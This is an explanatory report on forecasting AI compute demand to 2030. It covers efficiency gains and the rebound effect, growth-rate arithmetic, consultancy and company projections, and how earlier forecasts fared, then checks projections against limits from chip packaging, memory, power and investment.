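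A forecaster counting H100-equivalents should use the threefold figure, because competition does not reduce the number of operations and the unit already accounts for faster chips. Using the full price fall instead would make the estimate 5 to 37 times too low after three years.

A company can also change a price in a single day. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. It cut the price of the middle model, Terra, by 20% and did not change the price of the strongest, Sol.

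OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the price cuts to efficiency. Sol rewrote kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips, which helped reduce serving costs by 20%. Sol's experiments also made token generation over 15% more efficient. Even if the two gains multiply, they reduce the cost of a token by only about 30%, while Luna's price fell by 80%. The rest of the cut could come from earlier savings, a thinner profit margin or a wish to win customers, and outsiders cannot tell which.

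OpenAI also says that Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier at about one-seventeenth of the price per task. But the price of running the newest models rises three- to 18-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress*, because they are larger and reason at greater length. A role that always needs the latest model may therefore become more expensive, even though work that last year's best model could do soon becomes very cheap.

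### A role that needs 1,000 times today's training compute

Suppose training a system for a role with today's methods would take 1,000 times the compute of today's largest training run. Such a figure would probably come from extending a scaling law and would be very uncertain. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the requirement falls to 167 times today's largest run after one year, 28 times after two, 4.6 times after three and 0.8 times after four. A developer with no additional chips could train the system after 3.9 years.

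If the compute available for the largest run also grows 2.6-fold a year, like the world's capacity, the gap closes 15.6-fold a year and the wait is 2.5 years. Over that time, better methods contribute a factor of about 91 and extra hardware a factor of 11. In general,

years = ln 1,000 ÷ (ln of yearly algorithmic gain + ln of yearly hardware growth)

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Years with fixed hardware | Years if hardware grows 2.6-fold a year |
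|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 7.2 |
| 1.6-fold | 15 | 4.9 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 10-fold | 3.0 | 2.1 |

If efficiency gains are sixfold, growth in hardware brings the date forward by only 16 months, compared with ten years if they are 1.6-fold. So the importance of chip supply for training depends heavily on the rate of efficiency gains, which researchers know only very roughly.

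The column for fixed hardware is also too optimistic, because it assumes that research continues at full speed without new chips. Suppose a freeze left a laboratory with a third of the research compute it would otherwise have had. Under Tadepalli's formula, progress would slow to 61% of its former speed. A sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would fall to threefold, and the wait would grow from 3.9 years to 6.3.

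Training with more compute to get a model sooner also makes the model more expensive to run. By Hoffmann's rule, a model trained with 11 times today's compute has about 3.3 times as many parameters, so each token takes about 3.3 times as much compute to generate. A developer who waits for better methods gets a model of about today's size. For a role with hundreds of millions of users, the difference in running costs could matter far more than the cost of the training run.

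### Whether efficiency removes the need for more compute

For one task at a fixed standard, gains in efficiency eventually remove the need for large amounts of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. People who need only the abilities that frontier models had a year ago can therefore get them on hardware they may already own.

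Total compute is another matter, because people use more of something when it becomes cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect. When the rise in use outweighs the saving, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. In terms of compute,

total compute after ÷ total compute before = growth in use ÷ gain in efficiency

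If the compute per task falls to a tenth, total compute doubles if people run twenty times as many tasks and halves if they run only five times as many. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) asserts that AI is in the first situation, and that every tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, makes the same argument in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026). She writes that cheaper AI lets a company review every contract or prepare an analysis for each customer. OpenAI benefits if investors believe this, and Friar gives no figures for how use responded to the July price cuts.

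Gains in efficiency have not so far reduced total spending on compute at Anthropic or OpenAI. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that this spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and more than 20 times that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Over the same period, the price of any given level of performance fell steeply.

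Lower prices may not have caused the growth, because newer models can do work that older ones could not do at any price, and much of the spending goes on research. A better test would compare the use of one unchanged model before and after a price cut. After Luna's 80% cut, customers would have to use five times as many tokens to spend the same amount.

The rebound should be weak where compute is a small part of a task's cost. Suppose an agent's report costs $1 in compute and $9 for a person to check. Making the compute ten times cheaper lowers the total from $10 to $9.10, and few customers would order ten times as many reports because of a 9% saving. The rebound should also fade when people run out of useful work to hand over. For example, a firm has to file its tax return only once a year, even if an agent can prepare it very cheaply.

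Driving is probably the clearest case of an efficiency gain that greater use won't cancel out, since nobody will drive twice as far just because the car's chip draws half the power. If a fleet's owners halved the power each computer draws, the computers' total electricity use would fall by nearly half.

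## Projecting how demand for compute will grow

Cheaper AI can raise or lower total compute use, depending on how much more AI people use as a result, so a forecast for 2030 needs a separate estimate of demand. Most forecasters start from a yearly growth rate. Small differences in that rate lead to very large differences in projected demand within a few years.

### Growth rates and doubling times

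If a quantity grows g-fold a year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

and after n years it is g^n times as large. At 2.5-fold a year it doubles about every nine months and grows 98-fold in five years. At tenfold a year it doubles every 3.6 months and grows 100,000-fold.

Errors in an assumed growth rate compound each year. A forecast that assumes 2.75-fold annual growth when actual growth is 2.5-fold will be 10% too high after one year and 61% too high after five. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval from four to six. Over five years, fourfold annual growth would multiply compute by about 1,000, and sixfold growth would multiply it by nearly 7,800.

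Projections depend just as much on the period used to measure past growth. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, includes the 2023 surge. Over five years, a forecaster using the 3.3-fold rate would expect four times as much growth as one using the 2.5-fold rate. Bogaart and colleagues also see signs of further slowing, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

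The gap between 3.3 and 2.5 arises partly because one figure describes a stock and the other a flow. When sales growth slows after a surge, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because few of its chips date from before the surge. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed compute was 2.7 times that of 2024. If sales growth stays steady, the two rates eventually converge.

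### Current rates and what they count

| Quantity | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time | Growth over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations, notable AI models | Since 2010 | 4.3-fold | 5.7 months | 1,500-fold |
| Training operations, leading language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months | 3,100-fold |
| Peak 8-bit speed of the chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9.1 months | 98-fold |
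| Tokens all chips could produce with one fixed model | Estimate of May 2026 | 3.4-fold | 6.8 months | 450-fold |
| Capacity of all chips to run agents | One year, to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months | 2,100-fold |
| Tokens that providers served | Year to spring 2026 | About 10-fold | 3.6 months | 100,000-fold |

The top row comes from Our World in Data, a statistics publisher that uses Epoch AI's database of 1,102 notable models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, now has the highest estimated training compute, about 9.4×10^26 FLOP. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, the count includes fine-tuning as well as the main training, and an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one, so some of the growth in operations came from a switch to simpler arithmetic.

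The record for training compute may be growing more slowly than the trend. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is less than twice that for Grok 4, which came out 14 months earlier. Fivefold yearly growth would have produced a run of about 3.3×10^27 FLOP by then, three and a half times the actual record. But about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so the data may be missing a larger run.

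Growth in the computing power of chips sold depends on growth in spending and in performance per dollar, which a forecaster can check separately. Epoch AI (2026) calculates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, spending on chips must be growing about 1.7-fold a year. That is close to the growth in the largest cloud companies' total capital spending, which had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Quadrupling in about three years is growth of about 1.6-fold a year.

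The rate for running agents covers a single year when buyers were moving to chips with much better memory, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The 3.4-fold rate is more cautious. Epoch AI found that the chips' total arithmetic speed was growing 3.4-fold a year and their memory speed 4.1-fold, and reasoned that whichever grew more slowly would limit output in the long run.

The number of tokens served cannot keep growing tenfold a year for long unless capacity also grows faster. In spring 2026, providers were serving about 3% of the tokens that the Blackwell chips could have produced for short requests. If use grew tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, use would reach capacity in a little over three years. If capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, it would take about four and a half years. If providers could use only a seventh of the chips for this work, roughly the leading laboratories' share in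 2025, it would take less than a year and a half with capacity growing 3.4-fold. These estimates assume that the average model stays the same size. Providers can delay reaching the limit by serving smaller models, and have probably been doing so.

### Extending a trend

The simplest projection extends one of these growth rates into the future. It doesn't require a list of future uses, so it allows for uses nobody has thought of yet. Its weakness is that it assumes the causes of past growth will persist.

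Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes one cause of past growth that may not continue. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch their lines to AI chips quickly. Chip makers can convert that existing capacity only once. Growth rates from the years when they did so overstate how fast they can increase output once making more chips requires building new factories.

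Extrapolating from short periods is especially risky. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling about every month. If the median researcher's $600 a day doubled monthly for a year, it would reach $2.5 million a day. The doubling reflects people taking up a new tool, and it has to stop long before spending reaches that level.

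### Adding up expected uses

A forecaster can also apply the running-compute identity to each role and add up the results. This makes every assumption visible, so anyone who disagrees with one can change it. It is the only one of these methods that connects compute to particular roles.

However, errors in the inputs compound when the inputs are multiplied. If workers, tasks, tokens per task and operations per token are each uncertain by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of 16, though a typical error is about fourfold if the errors are independent. Epoch AI's estimate for software engineers ran from 0.2 to 4 billion tokens a second, even though they are one of the best-studied groups.

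The list of uses will also be incomplete. Few people in 2022 would have put coding agents near the top of such a list, yet Quilici and colleagues report that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of services that run models. The opposite mistake is to count everyone who could use a system as someone who will, as in a forecast for a billion office workers with no separate estimate of how many employers will buy the system.

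### Adding up companies' plans

Plans to build data centres are useful for projecting demand a year or two ahead, because the buildings due by then are already under construction. Plans for later years depend on finance and on customers who may not appear, even though they include specific sites, budgets and dates that make them look more reliable than an extrapolated trend.

Plans are also easy to count twice. In 2025 OpenAI announced 4.5 gigawatts of data centres with Oracle and a letter of intent for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Some of the Nvidia systems could be installed in the Oracle data centres, so the two announcements may partly describe the same sites. Adding them to Oracle's spending plans and Nvidia's expected sales could count one site three or four times.

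A company's planned total can also change quickly. In October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI had commitments for about 30 gigawatts, costing roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years. Four months later, CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The shorter period explains part of the difference, but a forecaster who had spread the $1.4 trillion evenly over eight years would still have expected considerably more by 2030.

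### Forecasts to 2030

McKinsey's *The cost of compute*, published in April 2025, projects that AI will need 156 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030, with 125 of those added between 2025 and 2030. Building that capacity would cost $5.2 trillion. About 60% of the money would go on chips and other computing hardware, 25% on power, cooling and electrical equipment, and 15% on land and construction. McKinsey also gives scenarios in which demand grows more slowly or more quickly.

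| Scenario | Capacity added, 2025–2030 | Investment | Investment per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 78 GW | $3.7 trillion | $47 billion |
| Central | 125 GW | $5.2 trillion | $42 billion |
| Accelerated | 205 GW | $7.9 trillion | $39 billion |

McKinsey assumes that efficiency gains will hardly reduce demand for compute. It cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose V3 model reportedly cut training costs about 18-fold and inference costs about 36-fold compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. McKinsey expects more experiments and training to use up these savings. Its forecast depends on this rebound effect, but it doesn't estimate the effect's size.

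Bain (2025) projects a larger capacity at a lower cost. It estimates that the world's computing requirements could reach 200 gigawatts by 2030, half of them in the United States, and that building the data centres would take about $500 billion a year. Cloud companies have typically sustained about $4 of revenue for each dollar of capital spending, so Bain concludes that the industry would need $2 trillion a year in revenue. Even if companies moved all their on-premises computing to the cloud and reinvested what AI might save them in sales, marketing, customer support and research, Bain estimates that the total would still fall $800 billion short.

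Bain's figure of $2 trillion a year in revenue depends heavily on the cost of building. McKinsey's central estimate of that cost is about $1 trillion a year, twice Bain's, for less capacity. At Bain's ratio of $4 in revenue for every $1 spent on building, the industry would need over $4 trillion a year. Some of the difference between the two cost estimates may arise because McKinsey counts power generation and transmission. Bain's ratio comes from the ordinary cloud business. AI chips may lose their value faster than ordinary cloud equipment, in which case the industry would need more than $4 in revenue for every $1 spent.

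Both firms sell advice to the companies whose spending they forecast, and a large, uncertain boom gives those companies a reason to buy it. Both also warn clients against building too much as well as too little. Their commercial interest is a reason to examine the assumptions before the headline figures, though it isn't evidence that the figures are wrong. Bain, at least, published a calculation that suggests its own scenario would be hard to pay for.

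Deloitte, another consultancy, expects demand for compute to rise four- to fivefold a year to 2030, or at least a thousandfold in five years. McKinsey projects that AI capacity will grow only fivefold over the same period, from 31 to 156 gigawatts. For both to be right, computing per watt would have to rise at least 200-fold by 2030, whereas it improved by a factor of 1.7 from the H100 to the GB200. The two forecasts are incompatible at face value, but Deloitte may mean something other than operations on chips, such as demand before gains in efficiency.

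The highest figure comes from Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis and sells its research to investors and chip companies. In an interview summarised by The Signal, a daily newsletter, he said total capital spending on AI could pass $10 trillion by the end of the decade. He expects Anthropic and OpenAI to hold most of the world's usable compute within a few years, because they earn more from it than other buyers and can outbid them.

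OpenAI's goals have been larger still, at least in capacity. In September 2025 Altman wrote that he wanted to build a "factory" that could add a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. Press reports that autumn described an internal goal of 250 gigawatts by 2033, which is more than McKinsey's 2030 figure for the whole world. OpenAI has an interest in making such statements, since suppliers that believe them will expand early and investors may provide the money.

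Yet these goals imply slower growth than OpenAI has already achieved. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of its data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, or about threefold a year. Reaching 30 gigawatts by 2033 would require growth of only 1.4-fold a year, and 250 gigawatts would require 1.8-fold. If the recent trend continued, OpenAI would reach 250 gigawatts in 2030, three years ahead of its most ambitious target.

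### How earlier forecasts turned out

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (May 2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. This was 11.5-fold growth a year, and a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon. The argument was also useful to OpenAI, which set up a profit-making arm the next year, partly on the grounds that it would need billions of dollars of computing.

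The trend had already stopped. Its last point was AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, at about 1.6×10^23 FLOP in October 2017. OpenAI's GPT-3, published in May 2020, took about twice that. If the record had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have risen more than 500-fold in between.

In February 2022 Sevilla and colleagues, several of whom went on to found Epoch AI, published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They collected 123 notable systems, many more than OpenAI had used, and found a doubling time of about six months since around 2010. For a separate group of very large models that began in late 2015, they found about ten months. The three doubling times give very different answers if a forecaster starts from GPT-3 and extends each one to September 2026:

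| Doubling time | Growth a year | Projected largest run | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months (OpenAI, 2018) | 11.5-fold | 1.7×10^30 FLOP | 1,800 times too high |
| 6 months (Sevilla and colleagues, all systems) | 4-fold | 2×10^27 FLOP | Twice too high |
| 10 months (Sevilla and colleagues, largest models) | 2.3-fold | 6×10^25 FLOP | 15 times too low |

Projecting from the six-month doubling time gave very accurate results. But the same paper gave a ten-month doubling time for the largest models, so a careful reader in 2022 might reasonably have used that one for GPT-3's successors, and the resulting projection would have been too low by a factor of 15. Epoch AI's projection later that year was also too low, by a factor of six for 2025.

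A month before Sevilla and colleagues' paper, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser published a report at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. They argued that OpenAI's trend could not last because the largest training run would soon cost about as much as the annual GDP of the United States. By their estimates, the trend could not continue past about the end of 2025 or 2026.

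Their arithmetic is correct. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, it would reach about 5×10^32 FLOP in September 2026, half a million times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. At the chip price assumed earlier, this would cost some $800 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output. The cost would have passed the annual output of the United States, about $30 trillion, in 2025.

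But this was an easy forecast, since growth had already slowed from the 3.4-month doubling trend four years before the report appeared. Lohn and Musser also concluded that progress could not keep relying mainly on ever more compute. The slower trend did continue, and their cost argument does not rule out further growth for some time. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level, and chips keep giving 49% more performance per dollar each year, a single run would not cost as much as annual US GDP until around 2034. Investors would surely refuse to fund such growth well before then, but this calculation cannot show when.

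Spending has been easier to predict than the size of training runs. The cloud companies' capital spending quadrupled, as Epoch AI had projected. Those companies publish budgets and sign contracts in advance, whereas a laboratory can decide within months to use its chips for experiments instead of one enormous run.

### The case that demand will disappoint

The strongest evidence for doubt is that companies have been slow to adopt AI. About a quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In a survey that McKinsey published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. If AI saved most of its buyers a lot of money, that share should have risen.

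Laboratories have made spending commitments that they can cover only if they grow fast. *Anthropic Commits $895BN. Quarterly Revenue* (2026), a news briefing by Ghosts in the Machine, reports, based on Anthropic's share filing, that the company has committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute. Its revenue from July to September was $17 billion, and it lost $23 billion. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in one quarter to 47% in the next.

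At the third quarter's rate, the commitments equal 13 years of revenue. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, cumulative revenue would pass the commitments within two years, or in nearly four years if growth were 15% a quarter. Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion a year is about a thirtieth of Bain's $2 trillion a year.

Telecommunications companies in the late 1990s are a well-known example of building for a growth rate that was wrong. They and even the US Department of Commerce repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found that it was roughly doubling each year. The companies laid far more cable than anyone would need for years, and several went bankrupt. The internet did become as important as its promoters had said, but not soon enough for those companies to repay their lenders.

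Revenue and usage data suggest that demand is still growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed sharply to 47% in a quarter, but at that rate revenue still doubles in less than six months. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the share of people using AI nearly every day has more than doubled. Business customers are also moving to products that use much more compute. In April 2026, companies' spending on OpenAI's agents overtook their spending on ChatGPT, according to Quilici and colleagues.

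Both sets of figures can be right, because the number of companies using AI is a poor measure of how much compute they use. An engineer whose agents write 5 million tokens a day uses as many tokens as 250 people who each send ChatGPT five messages a day of about 4,000 tokens. A million such engineers could therefore add more demand than a large rise in the share of businesses with an AI subscription. Demand from so few people is also less secure, because a change of policy at a few hundred large employers could remove much of it.

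Token counts can also overstate growth in demand for compute. They usually include input read from a cache, so if agents' sessions get longer, tokens served can rise tenfold while the compute used to serve them rises much less. Revenue is less prone to this problem, and so far it supports the view that demand is growing faster than the number of chips. But the laboratories' contracts run for years, and the adoption figures give little reason to be confident that this will still be true in 2030.

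### Why recorded use and orders can mislead

When providers run short of chips, their records show what they could serve, not what customers wanted:

recorded use = the smaller of demand and capacity

Suppose customers want 150 units of compute and a provider has 100. A year later, they want 600 and the provider has 250. Demand has grown fourfold, but recorded use has grown only 2.5-fold because it is limited by capacity. A forecaster who uses the 2.5-fold rate to project demand is mistaking growth in supply for growth in demand.

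Anthropic cuts its customers' usage limits at peak hours, which is a sign that some demand goes unrecorded. Another sign is that it pays a premium for short-term compute to avoid more cuts, which a company with idle chips would not do. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports from the company's filing that its $9.9 billion of compute and infrastructure costs in the third quarter included $5 billion for short-term commitments, which cost much more than the same compute under contracts lasting several years.

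Laboratories' own decisions can also reduce recorded use. According to The Signal's account of Patel's interview, they have begun to move chips from serving customers to research and training. Growth in tokens served could then slow even if customer demand has not fallen.

Orders can overstate demand during a shortage. A company that needs 100,000 chips and expects its supplier to deliver only half of any order has a reason to ask for 200,000. Once the shortage ends, it cancels the excess, and its orders halve although its needs haven't changed. In 2001, the network equipment maker Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory after customers cancelled duplicate orders they had placed with several suppliers during a shortage. AI chip buyers have had the same incentive to over-order since 2023, and outsiders can't see how many of their orders are duplicates.

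Use at today's low prices overstates future demand if providers cannot keep prices that low. Epoch AI notes that the main subscriptions have kept roughly the same price while people have started using them for much heavier work. Suppose each 1% rise in price reduces use by about 1.5%. If a provider had to double its price to cover its costs, use would fall to about 35% of its former level (2^−1.5). The 1.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has published a reliable figure for how strongly AI users react to price.

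Anthropic's accounts don't suggest a subsidy that large on average. Compute and infrastructure cost 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, so its customers paid more than the full cost of its chips, including those it used for research. But that share had risen from 48% the quarter before, and some subscribers may still pay $200 a month and use several times that in compute.

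## Checking a projection against chips, power and money

Compute use cannot exceed what suppliers build, although demand may exceed what providers record during a shortage. A projection for 2030 must therefore also be within what factories, power companies and investors can supply by then.

### Converting compute into physical quantities

The test has six steps.

1. Subtract the compute that already exists and divide the rest by the speed of one new chip.
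2. Convert the number of chips into wafers, the silicon discs that factories process, and into the packaging capacity needed to finish them.
3. Multiply the number of chips by the memory each one carries.
4. Multiply it by the power each one draws, including its share of servers and cooling.
5. Divide the total power by the size of a large site, which gives the number of sites to build.
6. Multiply the total power by the cost per gigawatt and spread the sum over the years available.

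The forecaster then compares each result with what suppliers can deliver by the same date. Whichever supply runs out first sets the pace. A teaching model from Stanford uses a simpler version:

growth in usable compute = the smallest of the growth rates of chips, memory, energy and network links

An input that grows slowly is no obstacle while there is plenty to spare, so growth rates alone can mislead. In 2024, Epoch AI calculated that 2 million H100s would take only about 5% of the wafers that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, could process for that generation. Packaging and memory were in much shorter supply.

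### A billion office workers by 2030

The highest estimate for a billion office workers was 420 million H100-equivalents. Suppose a forecaster projects that this much computing power will be running at the end of 2030. The world will have nearly 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, so chip makers would have to add about 370 million in four years. That is 148 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips, at 2.5 H100-equivalents each.

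Packaging joins the processor and its memory on a shared base. On the rough assumption that one wafer is enough for 15 packages of this size, the chips need about 10 million packaging wafers. TSMC expected to package some 34,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024 and planned to expand by 60% a year through 2026, which would bring it to about 87,000 a month now. It can package about 12 million wafers from 2027 to 2030 if it keeps growing at 60% a year, but only 7 million at 30%, the bottom of the range Epoch AI considered. The same assumptions give sales of about 31 million H100-equivalents in 2026, close to the roughly 30 million estimated from sales data.

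Faster chips would ease this limit. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but that the total computing power of its TPU shipments doubled.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory, made of chips stacked next to the processor, looks tighter. To supply enough for 148 million chips over four years, after about 12 million in 2026, memory makers would have to raise output by about 50% a year. In 2024, Epoch AI cited an analyst's forecast that output would grow 45% a year to 2028. The gap is probably wider than these figures suggest, because a GB300 carries 50% more memory than a GB200. This memory is already in short supply, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, 2026).

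A GB200 and its share of other equipment draw about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so 370 million H100-equivalents would draw about 310 gigawatts. But chips' operations per watt have been rising about 28% a year, and most of these chips would be made in the later years of the projection, so 120 gigawatts is a better estimate.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 TWh in 2025. The projection comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on policies governments have already set out (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026) attributes about three quarters of the increase to AI. That is about 390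 TWh a year, or an average of 44 gigawatts. If AI data centres run at 80% of their capacity on average, they need about 55 gigawatts of new capacity.

The chips sold in 2026 will take up about 25 of those 55 gigawatts. That leaves 30 for the next four years, a quarter of what the office workers would need.

To install 120 gigawatts in four years, builders would also have to finish a data centre the size of SpaceX's Colossus 2 every 11 or 12 days. Epoch AI's ranking of September 2026 lists Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, with an estimated 946 megawatts for computing equipment.

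Money is less of an obstacle to this projection. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centre at about $50 billion. At that price, 120 gigawatts would cost about $6 trillion, or $1.5 trillion a year over four years. *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a Bank of America forecast that data centre spending will rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion by 2028.

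| Limit | Needed for the projection, 2027–2030 | Likely supply |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 10 million wafers | 7 to 12 million |
| High-bandwidth memory | Output growth of 50% a year | 45% a year |
| Power for new AI chips | 120 gigawatts | 30 gigawatts, if the IEA is right |
| Spending | $1.5 trillion a year | $1 trillion in 2026, $2.1 trillion by 2028 |

Power is therefore the first limit this projection reaches. On the same assumptions, 30 gigawatts would power about 95 million more H100-equivalents, bringing the total to roughly 145 million. Even if laboratories keep half of all chips for training and other work, the rest would be nearly twice the middle estimate of 38 million for a billion office workers.

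### Whether the IEA's figure is a real ceiling

The IEA projects how much electricity data centres will use, which may not be the most they could get. Its figure for AI also looks low given current chip sales. At 80% load, the chips sold in 2026 would use about 175 TWh a year, nearly half the increase the IEA expects from AI over five years. Even at 50% load, they would use more than a quarter of that increase. Either chip sales will stop growing soon, many chips will sit idle, or AI data centres will use more electricity than the IEA expects.

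The investment figures suggest the same. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) gives the IEA's estimate of spending as $4 trillion by 2030. If that covers 2026 to 2030, it averages $800 billion a year, less than Bank of America's figure for 2026 alone, though the two may not count the same things. The IEA also found that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Earlier in 2026 it projected that their use would triple by 2030, or only about 25% growth a year. It expects equipment shortages to slow growth and says growth could be faster after 2030, once suppliers have expanded.

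### Why power takes longer than chips

Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a gas power plant costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, or $2,500 with equipment to capture its carbon dioxide, while H100 chips cost about $17,000 per kilowatt of power they draw. Having to pay for every power plant would add only about 20% to a developer's hardware costs. Epoch AI expected that figure to reach 40% by 2030, because the cost per chip operation was falling faster than the energy per operation.

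The difficulty is the time it takes to build and connect new power supplies. In the United States, a new transmission line takes about ten years, a new power plant waits about five to connect to the grid, and a large transformer can take two years to arrive. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026), projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting for connections worldwide, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres. The agency thinks that better use of existing lines and more flexible connection rules could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects fairly soon. According to IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report*, grid companies will also need to raise their annual investment by about half by 2030, from roughly $400 billion.

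World totals can hide local shortages. 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same IEA outlook, says that planned data centres in some of the main growth markets would need more power than those markets now use at their peak. Morales counts 93 large AI sites with a total planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand.

The largest planned sites would also be hard for a grid to manage. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) calculated in *From Barrier to Bridge* that a single 10-gigawatt campus would equal 6% of peak demand in PJM, the largest of the five American grid regions they examined, and 39% in New England. Grids rely on millions of customers switching things on and off at different times, but thousands of chips start and pause together in a training run, so a site's demand can change by tens or hundreds of megawatts in a second.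 Utilities also plan ten years or more ahead, while data-centre companies plan about five, and regulators expect utilities to avoid mistakes that a technology company could tolerate.

Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power. SpaceX's gas plant near Memphis grew from 27 turbines in February 2026 to 69 in July, with a capacity of more than 1.2 gigawatts. Construction is a minor limit at the speed SpaceX builds. It built the 300-megawatt Colossus 1 in 122 days, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect another of its buildings to reach 450 to 500 megawatts about five months after the walls started going up.

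Few companies may be able to power their data centres with on-site gas, because they are competing for the same turbines. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reports that supplies of both turbines and transformers have tightened. A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators, and the IEA estimates that this means installing 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre draws. About a fifth of the on-site gas projects planned in the United States have begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts of data-centre power by 2030, mostly in the United States.

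SpaceX's planned expansion is one check on the IEA's projection. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the company to grow from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to about 10 a year later. If it does, the 8 gigawatts it adds will be more than a quarter of the 30 that the IEA's projection leaves for the whole world to add through 2030.

### Epoch AI's study of training to 2030

The work of running models for a billion people can be spread over hundreds of sites, but a single training run is harder to divide, so its limits need a separate check. In August 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, and estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

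| Limit | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3×10^29 FLOP |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 FLOP |
| Delays in passing data between chips | Current set-ups | 3×10^30 to 10^32 FLOP |

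Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be possible, and that power would limit larger runs first, followed by chips.

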